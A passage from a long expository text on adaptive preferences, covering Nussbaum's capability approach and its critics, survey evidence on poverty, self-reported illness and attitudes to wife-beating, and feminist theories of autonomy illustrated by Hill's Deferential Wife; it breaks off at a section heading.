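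Nussbaum has another reason for wanting a standard independent of existing preferences, taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to value an object more once they own it, so how the law distributes things affects what people want. If laws help create preferences, defending those laws by pointing to the preferences is circular. The women at the kiln had grown up with its pay scale, so their acceptance of it can't show that it was fair.

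### The place of informed desire

Desire still has a role in Nussbaum's theory. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argues that in working out what makes a life go well, a desire matters only because satisfying it brings pleasure or because it points to something valuable. Nussbaum thinks this gives desire too little weight. In her view, people are "active and striving beings", and respecting them means giving some weight to what they strive for. She says that if the vast majority of people, over a long period, did not want the capabilities on her list, there might still be arguments for them, but they would lose one very important political reason in their favor.

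Nussbaum gives most weight to what people want when they are informed, secure against desperate need, and free from intimidation and hierarchy. Agreement among people in those conditions is evidence that her list of central capabilities is roughly right and that a society based on it would be stable.

Nussbaum's best evidence is that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to violent husbands, do not want to go back. She is using Elster's test, which says that if a preference survives a return to the old circumstances, the person has probably learned something. She also considers women who do return to domestic life or the veil. One of them, Hamida Khala, regretted giving up the veil, but when a lobby asked her to help make it compulsory for all women in Pakistan, she vehemently opposed the plan. She wanted a traditional life for herself but did not want to take the choice away from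 others.

This is a good answer to the objection that people sometimes give up a functioning they once had. The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Most of it comes from women in self-help groups and government programmes, and a philosopher visiting such a group is less likely to meet women who tried it and disliked it. Nussbaum acknowledges that the stories give an optimistic slant, but her concern is that they leave out men, whose habits often incline them to keep women in their current position.

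Nussbaum uses the example of "Haimanti", a 1913 story by Rabindranath Tagore. A young husband loves his wife and respects her mind. He sees that his parents' cruelty is destroying her health and that he could simply take her away, but he does nothing, and she dies. He has examined the customs that hold him back and decided that they are part of who he is, so he would pass a test of whether people endorse their preferences on reflection. Nussbaum concludes that informed desire and justice may converge over several generations, but that for now politics should rely on her list of central capabilities.

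### Jaggar's objection

If Nussbaum discounts the desires that conflict with her list of capabilities, it is unclear how much the remaining desires support it. The philosopher Alison Jaggar raises this problem in *Reasoning about well-being* (2006), where she finds the same fault in both of Nussbaum's justifications for the list, moral intuition and informed desire. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, people who already accept the list have the final authority to decide whose views are worth hearing. If an item is missing or does not belong there, the people most likely to notice may be the ones whose views Nussbaum sets aside.

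Suppose a woman says she would rather defer to her husband than own land. Nussbaum might reply that the woman is frightened or has never known anything else. That may be true, but if the only evidence is that she doesn't want land, Nussbaum would be discounting her view because she disagrees. Excluding people this way leaves only those who agree with Nussbaum. Jaggar thinks this is especially troubling when a Western philosopher decides which poor women in other countries have preferences that count.

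Nussbaum had answered part of this in 2000. She says that her list rests mainly on an argument that doesn't depend on people's desires, which play only a supporting role. The argument appeals to the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, which she tests against rival theories and firm moral judgments, such as the judgment that rape damages a person's dignity. She also says that whether a desire is informed depends on the situation in which a person forms it, so a frightened woman's request for land would be no better informed than her refusal.

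This is a fair reply to the charge that the list depends on counting preferences selectively, but the same problem arises with intuitions. Some people's intuitions will conflict with the list, and somebody has to decide whether those people are mistaken. The conditions for informed desire are not neutral either, since Nussbaum acknowledges that they resemble items on the list. She also applies them unevenly, because when choosing basic principles she counts a merely habitual preference for literacy but ignores one against it.

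Nussbaum can point out that listening to people has changed her mind. Her early lists included little about property, which she associated with American opponents of redistribution. But women in India cared intensely about holding land in their own names, and she came to think she had been muddled. She also added the capability to live in relation to animals and nature because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on it. Some South Asian participants considered this a romantic extravagance when people were suffering. Nussbaum grants that their disagreement should lower confidence in the item, but she kept it. Because both changes expanded the list, they are better evidence that she listens when people want something she had overlooked than that she would remove something they don't want.

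Nussbaum also rejects the idea that finding adaptive preferences in a subordinated group is a colonial habit. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, compared India under the British to a country house where most Indians had accepted the servants' quarters as their natural place. He thought recognising this was the beginning of independence. His example shows that such a diagnosis can help the people it describes. But Nehru wrote "we", and could speak from his own experience. Nussbaum calls herself doubly an outsider in the places she writes about, as a foreigner and as a middle-class person, so she can't claim the same authority.

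Jaggar wants to keep capabilities but suggests justifying them mainly through discourse ethics, in which the people affected discuss proposed norms with one another. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a version of this proposal. In LibreTexts, Ingrid Robeyns identifies a problem with it. If a group has learned to have low aspirations, its members may leave a capability off their list, as Sunita might leave off reading, because they believe they could never have it, even though social changes would put it within reach.

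So a theorist who filters the voices faces Jaggar's objection, but one who doesn't may let deprivation shape the list. Open discussion still seems the better risk, provided people can return to it later. A woman who hears her neighbour ask for schooling may begin to wonder about it herself, but a dissenter whom a philosopher has classed as uninformed has no obvious way to reopen the matter. Gavran Miloš (2026) takes the other side in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, defending a capability account of wellbeing against proceduralism.

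### Does protecting capabilities avoid paternalism?

Nussbaum wants governments to secure people's capabilities and let them choose their own functionings. A person with plenty of food may fast, and a woman with a degree may stay at home. Nussbaum compares this to religious freedom. A state can refuse to impose a religion, even one its officials believe to be true, and still require everyone to respect others' liberty of conscience. Within their protected liberties, people may act on desires that are ignorant, hasty or mistaken, as long as they don't harm others.

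This answers much of the charge of paternalism. If the kiln had been made to teach women to mould bricks, Jayamma could have taken the training or kept carrying bricks. The policy would not have interfered with her liberty, so it would not meet the first condition for paternalism. An equal-pay law is less clear-cut. It would prevent Jayamma from keeping her job by accepting less than a man, and if the owner then hired only men, she would lose work she depended on. But a legislator could defend the law as protecting other women, whose wages fall when one woman accepts less, and a law with that purpose is not paternalistic in the usual sense.

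New opportunities also change what people want, and Nussbaum welcomes this. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2014), she says that the presence of capabilities in a society prevents "pessimistic adaptive preferences" and encourages people to hope. Parents who want their daughters to be content with a traditional life may reasonably feel that the state has taken sides, and it has, although it did so by giving their daughters more choices.

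In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon argues that Nussbaum's account is still open to the objection, and defends a strictly anti-paternalist version of the capability approach. A critic could reasonably remain unsatisfied, because Nussbaum's distinction between capability and functioning protects people from being forced to live in a particular way but does not give them a say in which opportunities a decent life must include. A woman may resent the official judgment that her life falls below the minimum even if nobody makes her change it.

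### How far capability theorists depend on adaptation

Respecting people's choices also brings back the original problem. Robeyns points out that a person may have a capability but believe that she doesn't, or that she ought not to use it. Suppose the government builds Sunita a school, guarantees her a place and finds her a job she could do once she can read, but she stays away because she thinks reading is not for women like her. Measured by real opportunities, she now looks much more like Rekha. A theorist who looks only at capabilities will treat her absence as a free choice, just as an economist who looks only at how people feel took her satisfaction rating of 7 at face value.

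Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Both writers regard such a systematic pattern as an injustice. It does not show that any particular teenager chose badly, since someone from a poor family might have had a good reason to start earning.

Adaptation is therefore a problem for capability theorists as well as for the economists they criticise, though how serious it is depends on the theory. A theory with a fixed list that measured only functionings would avoid both of Robeyns's difficulties, but it would give people no say in what is on the list and would treat Rekha's fast as hunger. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real and that capability theorists cannot ignore it, but she warns them not to see it everywhere. She quotes the development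 researcher David Clark, who concluded that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support. She suggests that researchers with large datasets check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender. This may let them detect adaptation, but she doubts that they can always remove its effects from the data.

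## Evidence on whether people adapt to deprivation

Sunita, who rated her life 7 out of 10 with no food in the house, could have arrived at that number in several ways. Suppose the interviewer had also visited five years earlier, when she answered 4, and her circumstances hadn't changed since. On both visits she lacked enough food, clean water, a wage and schooling. Suppose too that her feeling about her life starts at 10 and falls by a fixed number of points for each thing she wants but lacks. She turns that feeling into a score, and may adjust the score before she says it aloud.

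| | Missing things she wants | Points each one costs her | How she feels | Added by using the scale differently | Added by what she thinks she should say | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Now, if she wants less | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Now, if she minds less | 4 | 0.75 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Now, if her scale has shifted | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
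| Now, if she is being polite | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

If Sunita wants less, she no longer wants the wage or the schooling. Only this row contains an adaptive preference. If she minds less, she still wants all four things but has got used to going without them. If her scale has shifted, she feels as bad as ever, but 10 now means the best life in her village rather than the best life she could imagine. If she is being polite, she would say 4 in private but gives a higher number because her mother-in-law is in the room.

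These differences matter for the four-step argument. A Sunita who wants less might turn down a free place at school, and somebody would then have to decide how much weight to give her refusal. The other three Sunitas would take the place, so an official who ignores their survey score of 7 and builds the school has still given them something they want.

### Experiments on options that close

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read a forecast, supposedly from experts who had called the last four elections correctly. The forecasts varied between a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore and a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. Everyone then rated, from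 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be.

Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, an example of sour grapes. They also rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when he seemed likely to win, which the psychologists call a sweet lemon. Democrats likewise rated a Gore presidency lower when he seemed likely to lose, but the evidence that they rated a Bush presidency higher when he seemed likely to win was weaker (p = 0.07). Independents and undecided voters showed no clear shift, perhaps because they cared less who won.

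The effect was small next to party loyalty. The published statistics imply that party accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings of Bush that other factors leave unexplained, while the forecast accounts for about 4%. These partisans resemble a fox who lowers his rating of grapes from 10 to 9 and still prefers them to raspberries, which he rates 6, whereas Elster's fox lowered his rating of grapes to 2, below raspberries.

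Some of these voters handed their answers directly to a researcher, so they may only have wanted to sound like good losers. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 203 Stanford students answered anonymously. The students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a small or very large increase or decrease in their tuition fees. They rated a very large change as more desirable the more likely it was, whether fees were going up or down. The likelihood of a small change did not affect their ratings. They never rated an increase as highly as a decrease.

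Other experiments find that people want a thing more when they are told they can't have it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggest that the reaction depends on whether the restriction is certain. They told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law still needed a majority vote, which it would probably get. The second group favoured lower limits more than the first did, and the third favoured them less, although the evidence for the third group was borderline (p = 0.06). Both shifts were clear among frequent drivers and about equal in size (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40), but infrequent drivers showed neither.

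A second experiment, with 258 American adults, came closer to the fable because it measured how much people valued the freedom they were losing. Participants read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about an American ban cared less about using a phone at the wheel than those who read about an Indian one. If there was even a small chance that officials would vote the ban down, those who read about an American ban cared more.

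People who learn that a restriction might be lifted may want what it denies them more than ever. This fits Elster's suggestion that soldiers allowed themselves to hope for promotion only once it became a real possibility, and the rise in discontent among women in Andhra Pradesh when a government programme suggested that their village could change. If people are calm about a restriction because it looks permanent, their calm is a poor guide to how they would react to a chance of removing it. Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize even when they are certain, for example if the American government announced that it would arrange all marriages.

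Kristin Laurin later looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. She used a Facebook page to survey San Francisco residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property, 29 of them the day before the ban began and 50 in the following week. The second group was more positive about the ban, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. Americans also became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his inauguration, although in both cases the only change was that people now had to live with the outcome.

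*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes her study of smokers in Ontario, which found something different. The province was about to ban smoking in places like parks and restaurant patios, and smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did there. Those who answered again after the ban began said they had done less of it there than they had first reported, while those who answered again just before the ban gave the same estimates as before. The ban seems to have changed what people remembered, or were willing to admit, about their past. A researcher who had only the later answers might conclude that the ban had deprived smokers of very little.

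Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested whether people who fail at something come to value it less, as the fox does in the fable of the sour grapes. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen 2020) summarizes their six experiments, which involved 1,304 people. In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. Those who received poor feedback predicted that a top score on the real test would make them less happy than those who received good feedback predicted. But when everyone received a top score, the two groups were equally happy. *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, in Scientific American, reports that the experiments took place in Norway and the United States. The researchers had also considered the opposite possibility, that failure would make success more appealing.

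These experiments are good evidence for step 1 of the argument, that constraint can shape what people want. Only the last set helps much in assessing step 2, because it compares how much people expected to enjoy something with how much they enjoyed it when they got it. The people who had failed underestimated how much they would enjoy success, so their lack of enthusiasm was poor evidence of what was good for them. None of the experiments shows that people adjust without noticing, as Elster's account requires. Most participants were students, voters or drivers who had just read a short text, and twenty years of hunger may affect people's preferences differently.

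### Life satisfaction during long poverty

Panel surveys interview the same people year after year, so they can show whether a person's reported life satisfaction recovers after she becomes poor. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used a German panel that covered almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The paper counted a person as poor if her household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60% of the national median. It then compared her answers while she was poor with her answers at other times, so that differences in how cheerful people naturally are could not distort the result.

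A person just below the poverty line scored 0.14 points lower than when she was not poor, a difference about as large as the gain from marriage. At half the poverty line, the difference was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after a separation.

To see whether the drop faded, the economists took the first spell of poverty they could observe for each person, 8,115 spells in all, and sorted the answers by how long the person had been poor. The drop stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points however long people had been poor. In the economists' words, poverty "starts bad and stays bad". Adaptation could have been hidden if people were also getting poorer, but allowing for the depth of their poverty made no difference. The one exception was a partial recovery among women who had been poor for at least five years. It came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, some of whom may have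 been getting over the death of a husband. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells among women lasted at least five years.

If these people had come to want less, mind less, use the scale more generously or hide their dissatisfaction, their scores should have risen, as Sunita's did in the table. Their scores stayed low, which is evidence against all four being common reactions to becoming poor, unless something else in their lives was getting worse at about the same rate.

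An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Poverty and Well-Being* (2013), found that people who had once been poor were less satisfied even after they escaped poverty, and that several spells of poverty did more damage when they came one after another. Caspar Kaiser's *People do not adapt* (2020) used German and British data and found that people do not adapt to changes in income more generally.

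This is some evidence against Sen's view that people complain less the longer they are deprived. The German results suggest that a banker who lost everything last month will still be complaining in five years, but they are much weaker evidence about a labourer who has always been poor. To know how long a person had been poor, Clark and colleagues had to leave out everyone who was already poor when first interviewed, so someone like Sunita, who grew up without the things she lacks, would not be in the sample. Comparing each person with herself over time also can't detect expectations that were low from the start. The deprivation studied is also milder than Sunita's, since a person just under the German poverty line usually has running water and can read.

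### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen's own evidence concerns people who have been deprived for most of their lives. His editorial *Health* (2002) distinguishes an internal view of health, based on what patients perceive, from an external one, based on what doctors observe. People in the Indian state of Kerala are the most literate in the country and live to about 74, yet they report more illness than people in any other state. People in Bihar, who are much poorer and die younger, report little. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala, so self-reports alone would rank Bihar as the healthiest of the three and the United States as the sickest.

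*Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that the pattern persists across surveys from different years. Reported illness stays well above the national average in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab, and far below it in Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. Sen's explanation is that people with little schooling and few doctors come to regard treatable conditions as normal. But people in Kerala also live long enough to develop the illnesses of old age, and they have doctors who can tell them what is wrong. Comparing whole states can't separate these explanations.

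Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, compared individuals by education. They reasoned that if deprived people fail to notice illness, people with no education should report less of it than the most educated. They used three large national surveys from between 1995 and 2004 and four measures, including sickness in the past fifteen days and poor overall health. People with no education reported more illness on every measure. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people in poor countries say about their health.

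This is strong evidence that deprived people don't underreport illness so much that they look healthier than everyone else, but they may still underreport it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of those say so, while 25 of every 100 educated people are ill and all of them say so. The survey will record 30 ill people in the first group and 25 in the second, so the uneducated group will correctly appear sicker even though the survey has missed half of its illness.

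To find out how much a survey misses, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what people say. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) uses a 2010 survey of older people in four states, in which staff took three blood pressure readings from each person. Of the 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in the sample, 43% had high blood pressure, but only 17% reported it.

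| | Reported high blood pressure | Tested high | Of those who tested high, share who did not report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |

Self-reported high blood pressure was eleven times as common in Kerala as in Rajasthan, but when blood pressure was measured, high readings were more common in Rajasthan. This is another example of Sen's paradox. Kerala's reported and measured totals match, but only because errors cancel out. Of the people there with normal readings, 28% said they had high blood pressure, though some of them were probably taking medicine that worked.

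These figures support step 3 for one kind of fact, since a health worker with a blood pressure cuff knows something about a villager in Rajasthan that the villager does not. But they are weak evidence of adaptation. The survey asked whether a health professional had ever told the person that they had high blood pressure, and someone who had never seen a doctor would truthfully answer no. High blood pressure also often causes no symptoms, so even a person with high hopes for their health could have it without knowing. Onur and Velamuri note that the gap between reported and tested rates was similar in size to one found in England. They also found that literate people were about 7 percentage points less likely to miss the condition, but that richer households did no better than poorer ones. These results look more like a lack of information than people learning to want less, and a person who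 lacks information can usually be told. The readings don't help with step 4 either, since a patient who learns her result may still refuse the tablets.

The results for lung disease were more extreme. Tests found it in 43% of people, of whom 96% had not reported it. Lung disease causes symptoms such as coughing and breathlessness, so some of these people may have come to think of their symptoms as normal. Others may have mistaken them for a passing infection. But only about half of the people surveyed had a usable test result, so the exact figures are less reliable.

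Two other studies examined whether Indians in different circumstances judge the same health differently. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) looked for scale shift among 33,940 people aged 60 and over. If two women have the same disabilities, chronic illnesses and time spent in hospital, but one calls her health good and the other calls it poor, they may be drawing the line between good and poor in different places. The study found that women in different regions used the scale differently. Within a region, men and women used it in much the same way, as did people with and without primary schooling.

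This suggests that some of the gap between Kerala and Bihar comes from how people in different parts of India answer the question, but it gives little support to the idea that less educated people have learned to call bad health good. However, if uneducated people moved every line on the scale by the same amount, the method would not detect it, because their answers would look exactly like those of slightly healthier people. A general lowering of standards, which is what Sen has in mind, might take that form.

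Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* by describing the same imaginary health conditions to 2,311 adults in five states. Each description covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. People then chose between ten years in that condition and a shorter time in perfect health. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years in severe pain values life with that pain at 0.6. A person who had learned to put up with bad health might give up fewer years to avoid it.

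Valuations varied with factors including age, religion, family type and state of residence, but schooling and wealth were not among them. People who were ill rated the same condition as worse than healthy people did. Adaptation would predict the reverse, which is what studies of disability often find. Jyani and colleagues conclude that differences in what people value can't explain why some groups report more illness than others. That seems right about what people want, and it undermines step 1 for health in general. But the interviewers described every symptom, and a woman may value being free of pain as much as anyone and still not think of her own backache as an illness. The widows in the Bengal survey, almost none of whom called their health poor, might have given up just as many years as the widowers.

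### Answers about wife-beating in Bangladesh

Large surveys in many countries ask women whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife if, for example, she burns the food or goes out without telling him. Many women say yes. An observer could easily take these answers as proof that the women have come to accept their own mistreatment.

Sidney Schuler, Kathryn Yount and colleagues interviewed people in rural Bangladesh at length about the questions to learn what such answers mean. Some women who said yes were describing what people around them thought, and did not necessarily agree. Answers also depended on the circumstances a woman imagined. A wife who neglected her children on purpose seemed to deserve less sympathy than one who couldn't help it, but the standard questions don't specify which is the case. In an experiment, adding such details to the questions changed women's answers.

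A woman who says yes because she is reporting her neighbours' opinion is like the polite Sunita in the last row of the table. Her answer tells us something about her village, and perhaps about what is safe to say there, but not yet about what she wants. Step 1 fails in her case because the survey has not found a preference that constraint could have shaped. Other women may sincerely believe that a disobedient wife should be beaten. Vasanti, who thought her husband's violence was bad but part of a woman's lot, could have answered yes or no. To tell these women apart, an interviewer has to ask more questions, preferably in private, without the husband present.

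## Whether preferences shaped by oppression can be autonomous

Suppose an interviewer in Bangladesh speaks to a woman alone, promises confidentiality and spells out the circumstances. If the woman still says, calmly and with reasons, that a wife should obey her husband, her answer is good evidence of what she thinks. But philosophers disagree about whether the opinion is fully her own, since she may hold it only because everyone around her has treated her as less important than the men in her family.

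Internalized oppression occurs when members of a subordinated group accept the norms that subordinate them. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, point out that oppression can make a person less autonomous by blocking her options and by stunting her ability to reflect on herself and the norms around her. Whether the woman's preference for obedience is autonomous matters to step 4 of the four-step argument because, if it is not, an outsider may see no reason not to interfere with it.

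### The Deferential Wife

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman now known as the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he chooses and has sex whenever he wants it. She moves to a new city, away from her friends, so that he can take a better job. He does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. When feminists challenge her, she agrees that women are at least men's equals, but she thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

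In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett adds the stipulations that nobody threatens the Deferential Wife, that divorce would not ruin her, and that she does not defer because her other options are worse. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many and probably most women who commit to unequal relationships are making the best of bad options. But a woman who grudgingly defers to keep a roof over her head is like someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Her problem is her options, and her values may be perfectly sound. The stipulations remove that problem, so if anything is wrong in the Deferential Wife's case, only her values or the way she came by them can explain it.

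A wife who serves her husband while knowing that she is free not to passes one of Elster's tests, but that doesn't seem enough to show that her preference is autonomous. She may have learned to defer as a girl, when nobody offered her anything else, and kept the habit after other options opened up. Her preference would then be adaptive in origin even though no constraint sustains it today.

### Endorsement and reflection

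According to procedural theories, a preference is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the modern versions to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s. Both wanted to distinguish a person who gives in to a temptation she despises from one who acts on values she holds, because only the second person's decision seems worth protecting.

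Frankfurt explains autonomy with two levels of desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire she does not identify with. A person acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on, and wants this wholeheartedly, with no reservations and no felt need to keep deliberating. The Deferential Wife easily meets this standard, because she wants to please her husband, wants to be the kind of woman who wants that, and has no doubts about it.

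Dworkin puts more weight on the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire or would rather override it, and he wants this reflection to be free of manipulation by others. On his view, the Deferential Wife is autonomous if she could step back from her deference and change it, unless her upbringing counts as manipulation. Dworkin's critics and defenders would disagree about whether it does.

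Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes, which Colburn used against Elster, is also a problem for theories with two levels of desire. The wife wants to have no disobedient desires. On Frankfurt's theory, her wish to be obedient represents her, and her reluctance to wash the dishes is alien to her. But the reluctance could easily be what represents her, as the one thing her upbringing failed to train out of her. Adding a third level, at which she examines her wish to be obedient, does not help, because the same upbringing may have shaped that level and any level above it. Frankfurt replies that the series can stop once a person commits herself without reservation. But someone would pass this test if a hypnotist had implanted both a desire and the wholehearted endorsement of it, and a sufficiently thorough upbringing might have the same effect.

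Friedman argued in 1986 that placing a person's "true self" at the top of the hierarchy of desires begs the question. She proposed that desires at different levels should fit together, with none automatically taking priority. The woman at the sink fails this test as long as she remains reluctant. The Deferential Wife passes because she has no conflicting desires. This is awkward, because the more completely her upbringing has taught her to defer, the better she does on the test.

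### The history of a desire

John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by looking at how it developed. In his 1991 version, a competent person's desire is her own if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. In his 2009 version, she must be able to reflect on that history without feeling alienated from the desire, meaning without condemning or recoiling from it.

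Suppose someone reminds the Deferential Wife how she came to defer. Her parents praised her for giving way to her brothers, and her teachers asked the boys what they wanted to be and asked her whom she wanted to marry. Christman asks whether she minds this history. If she is disgusted and starts to see her deference as something other people did to her, it was not autonomous, but if she says that her parents raised her well, it was. Colburn would ask instead whether she could go on deferring once she knew the cause.

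Paul Benson objects with the example of an eighteen-year-old student, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She does well in her studies and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Benson doubts that she would have resisted the idea that her worth depends on her looks if she had watched herself absorbing it, because she holds it too deeply. The same is probably true of the Deferential Wife, because by the time she is old enough to judge her upbringing, she will judge it by the standards she learned from it.

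### Friedman and Meyers

Friedman's later theory, from 2003, is content-neutral, meaning that no particular value disqualifies a preference. A person is autonomous when she acts on wants that she has endorsed on reflection and that express what she deeply cares about. This reflection can be unconscious and can involve emotions. Friedman applies the theory even to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks that coercion makes the woman's choice a less reliable guide to what she cares about, but that the choice could still be autonomous, since she may value her marriage vows above her own future autonomy. Vasanti's choice to stay would probably not count as autonomous, because she seems to have stayed mainly out of fear and resignation.

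The Deferential Wife meets Friedman's threshold for autonomy if service to her family is among her deepest commitments. But Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and ranks the wife below women who reject norms that devalue autonomy. This is surprising for a content-neutral theorist, because if two women have reflected equally well, only the content of their values could rank one above the other.

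Diana Meyers has a better procedural explanation of what might be missing. She thinks of autonomy as a set of skills for discovering what one wants, defining who one is and directing one's life accordingly. She argues that a girl's upbringing can leave some of these skills undeveloped. A woman may be good at everyday decisions but never have asked herself whether she wants to be a mother. Hill says that the Deferential Wife tends not to form interests of her own, which suggests, without any judgment of her values, that her skills of self-definition are weak.

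The diagnosis also suggests that an outsider could help a woman strengthen her own judgment. Meyers describes education programmes about female genital cutting, one of which asked women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to other cultures. The organisers may well hope for a particular answer, but the exercise can strengthen a woman's judgment without forcing that answer on her. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* likewise defends procedural conditions, and applies them to a person's past, present and future instead of to a single moment of choice.

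The main objection to all these theories is that they may count servile people as autonomous. Garnett argues that the problem is general, because if autonomy is rule by a person's real self, and her psychology determines what that self is, then almost any attitude can belong to it, including deference. A procedural theorist can accept this result. A nun who vows obedience gives up many decisions, but it would be odd to conclude that she did not decide to become a nun. Friedman thinks that traditionally subordinate lives can express values worth caring about, and that a theory should leave room for such lives. It is harder to accept that someone is autonomous if she never developed the habit of asking what she wanted.

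### Limits on what an autonomous person can value

Substantive theorists add requirements for autonomy that concern a person's values, her regard for herself or her social conditions. The strongest substantive theories rule out some preferences as autonomous because of their content.

Natalie Stoljar defends what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences arising from oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) applies her theory to Hill's Deferential Wife. On this theory, the wife is not autonomous insofar as she acts on the false norm that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. This requires some interpretation because the wife says that women are men's equals, so Stoljar has to find the falsehood in her belief about a wife's proper role.

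Hill's own complaint was that the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt thinks that even with full information, good reasoning and a vivid sense of every alternative, the wife would still choose to defer, because servility is part of who she takes herself to be. She would need something like a conversion to choose otherwise. If Babbitt is right, the facts and careful reasoning that Harsanyi asks for would not be enough to correct her preferences.

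Strong substantive theories support the conclusion that many feminists want, but it is unclear why a false belief should stop a person from governing herself, since people often govern themselves badly. Sonya Charles proposes that only false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression undermine autonomy, but Garnett points out that someone who believes he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow may still be self-governed today. Stoljar identifies something bad about the Deferential Wife's values, but she needs a further argument to show that acting on them is a failure of autonomy rather than a mistake.

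### Self-worth

Benson's own theory is weaker in that it leaves people free to value anything. It requires a person to see herself as worthy to act, and as competent to answer for her conduct by standards she thinks others could fairly apply to her.

Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her passionate outbursts as a sign of mental illness. She trusts him and the science he cites, so she comes to believe that she is unstable. Her reasoning is intact, and the evidence she has been given seems to support her conclusion. But she no longer trusts herself to act, and Benson thinks she has lost her autonomy along with her self-worth.

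The Deferential Wife would fail this test if she defers because she thinks her own judgment counts for little. But Hill's description also allows a reading in which she is proud of her work, confident that she does it well, and able to defend herself at length if a neighbour accused her of neglecting her husband. Stoljar makes the same objection using the student who worries about her looks. The student's beauty routine may be how she maintains her self-worth by the fashion industry's standards, and she feels quite competent to answer for herself by those standards. Benson's theory therefore deals better with oppression that makes women doubt themselves than with oppression that leaves them feeling sure of themselves.

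### Answering to other people

Andrea Westlund thinks autonomy requires something more demanding than confidence, a disposition to hold oneself answerable for one's commitments when someone else challenges them. She imagines two religious fundamentalists who both accept a subordinate position, and she counts as autonomous only the one who will listen to criticism and respond to it, even if it never persuades her.

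Like procedural theories, Westlund's places no limits on what a person may value, but its definition of autonomy involves other people. A woman may wholeheartedly endorse her desires in private and still be unable to answer for them. Benson doubts that the theory is neutral, since anyone who holds herself answerable must apply some expectation to herself.

Westlund thinks that a woman like the Deferential Wife will almost always fail. If asked why she moved to the new city, she will say that her husband wanted to. If asked why that settled the matter, she will give his reasons, because she has none of her own. But Hill's wife does answer feminists, by conceding their point about equality and saying what she thinks a wife is for. That could be a real defence of her commitment or a formula she repeats to end the conversation. We can't tell which from Hill's description, but an interviewer could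 find out by asking a few more questions.

The usual objection is that Westlund's test is too easy to pass, because people who have embraced an oppressive norm are often its most fluent advocates. Westlund accepts that some of them are autonomous, which seems right if autonomy is self-government rather than good judgment. But this means her theory cannot support the intuition that internalized oppression always damages autonomy.

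### Power and options

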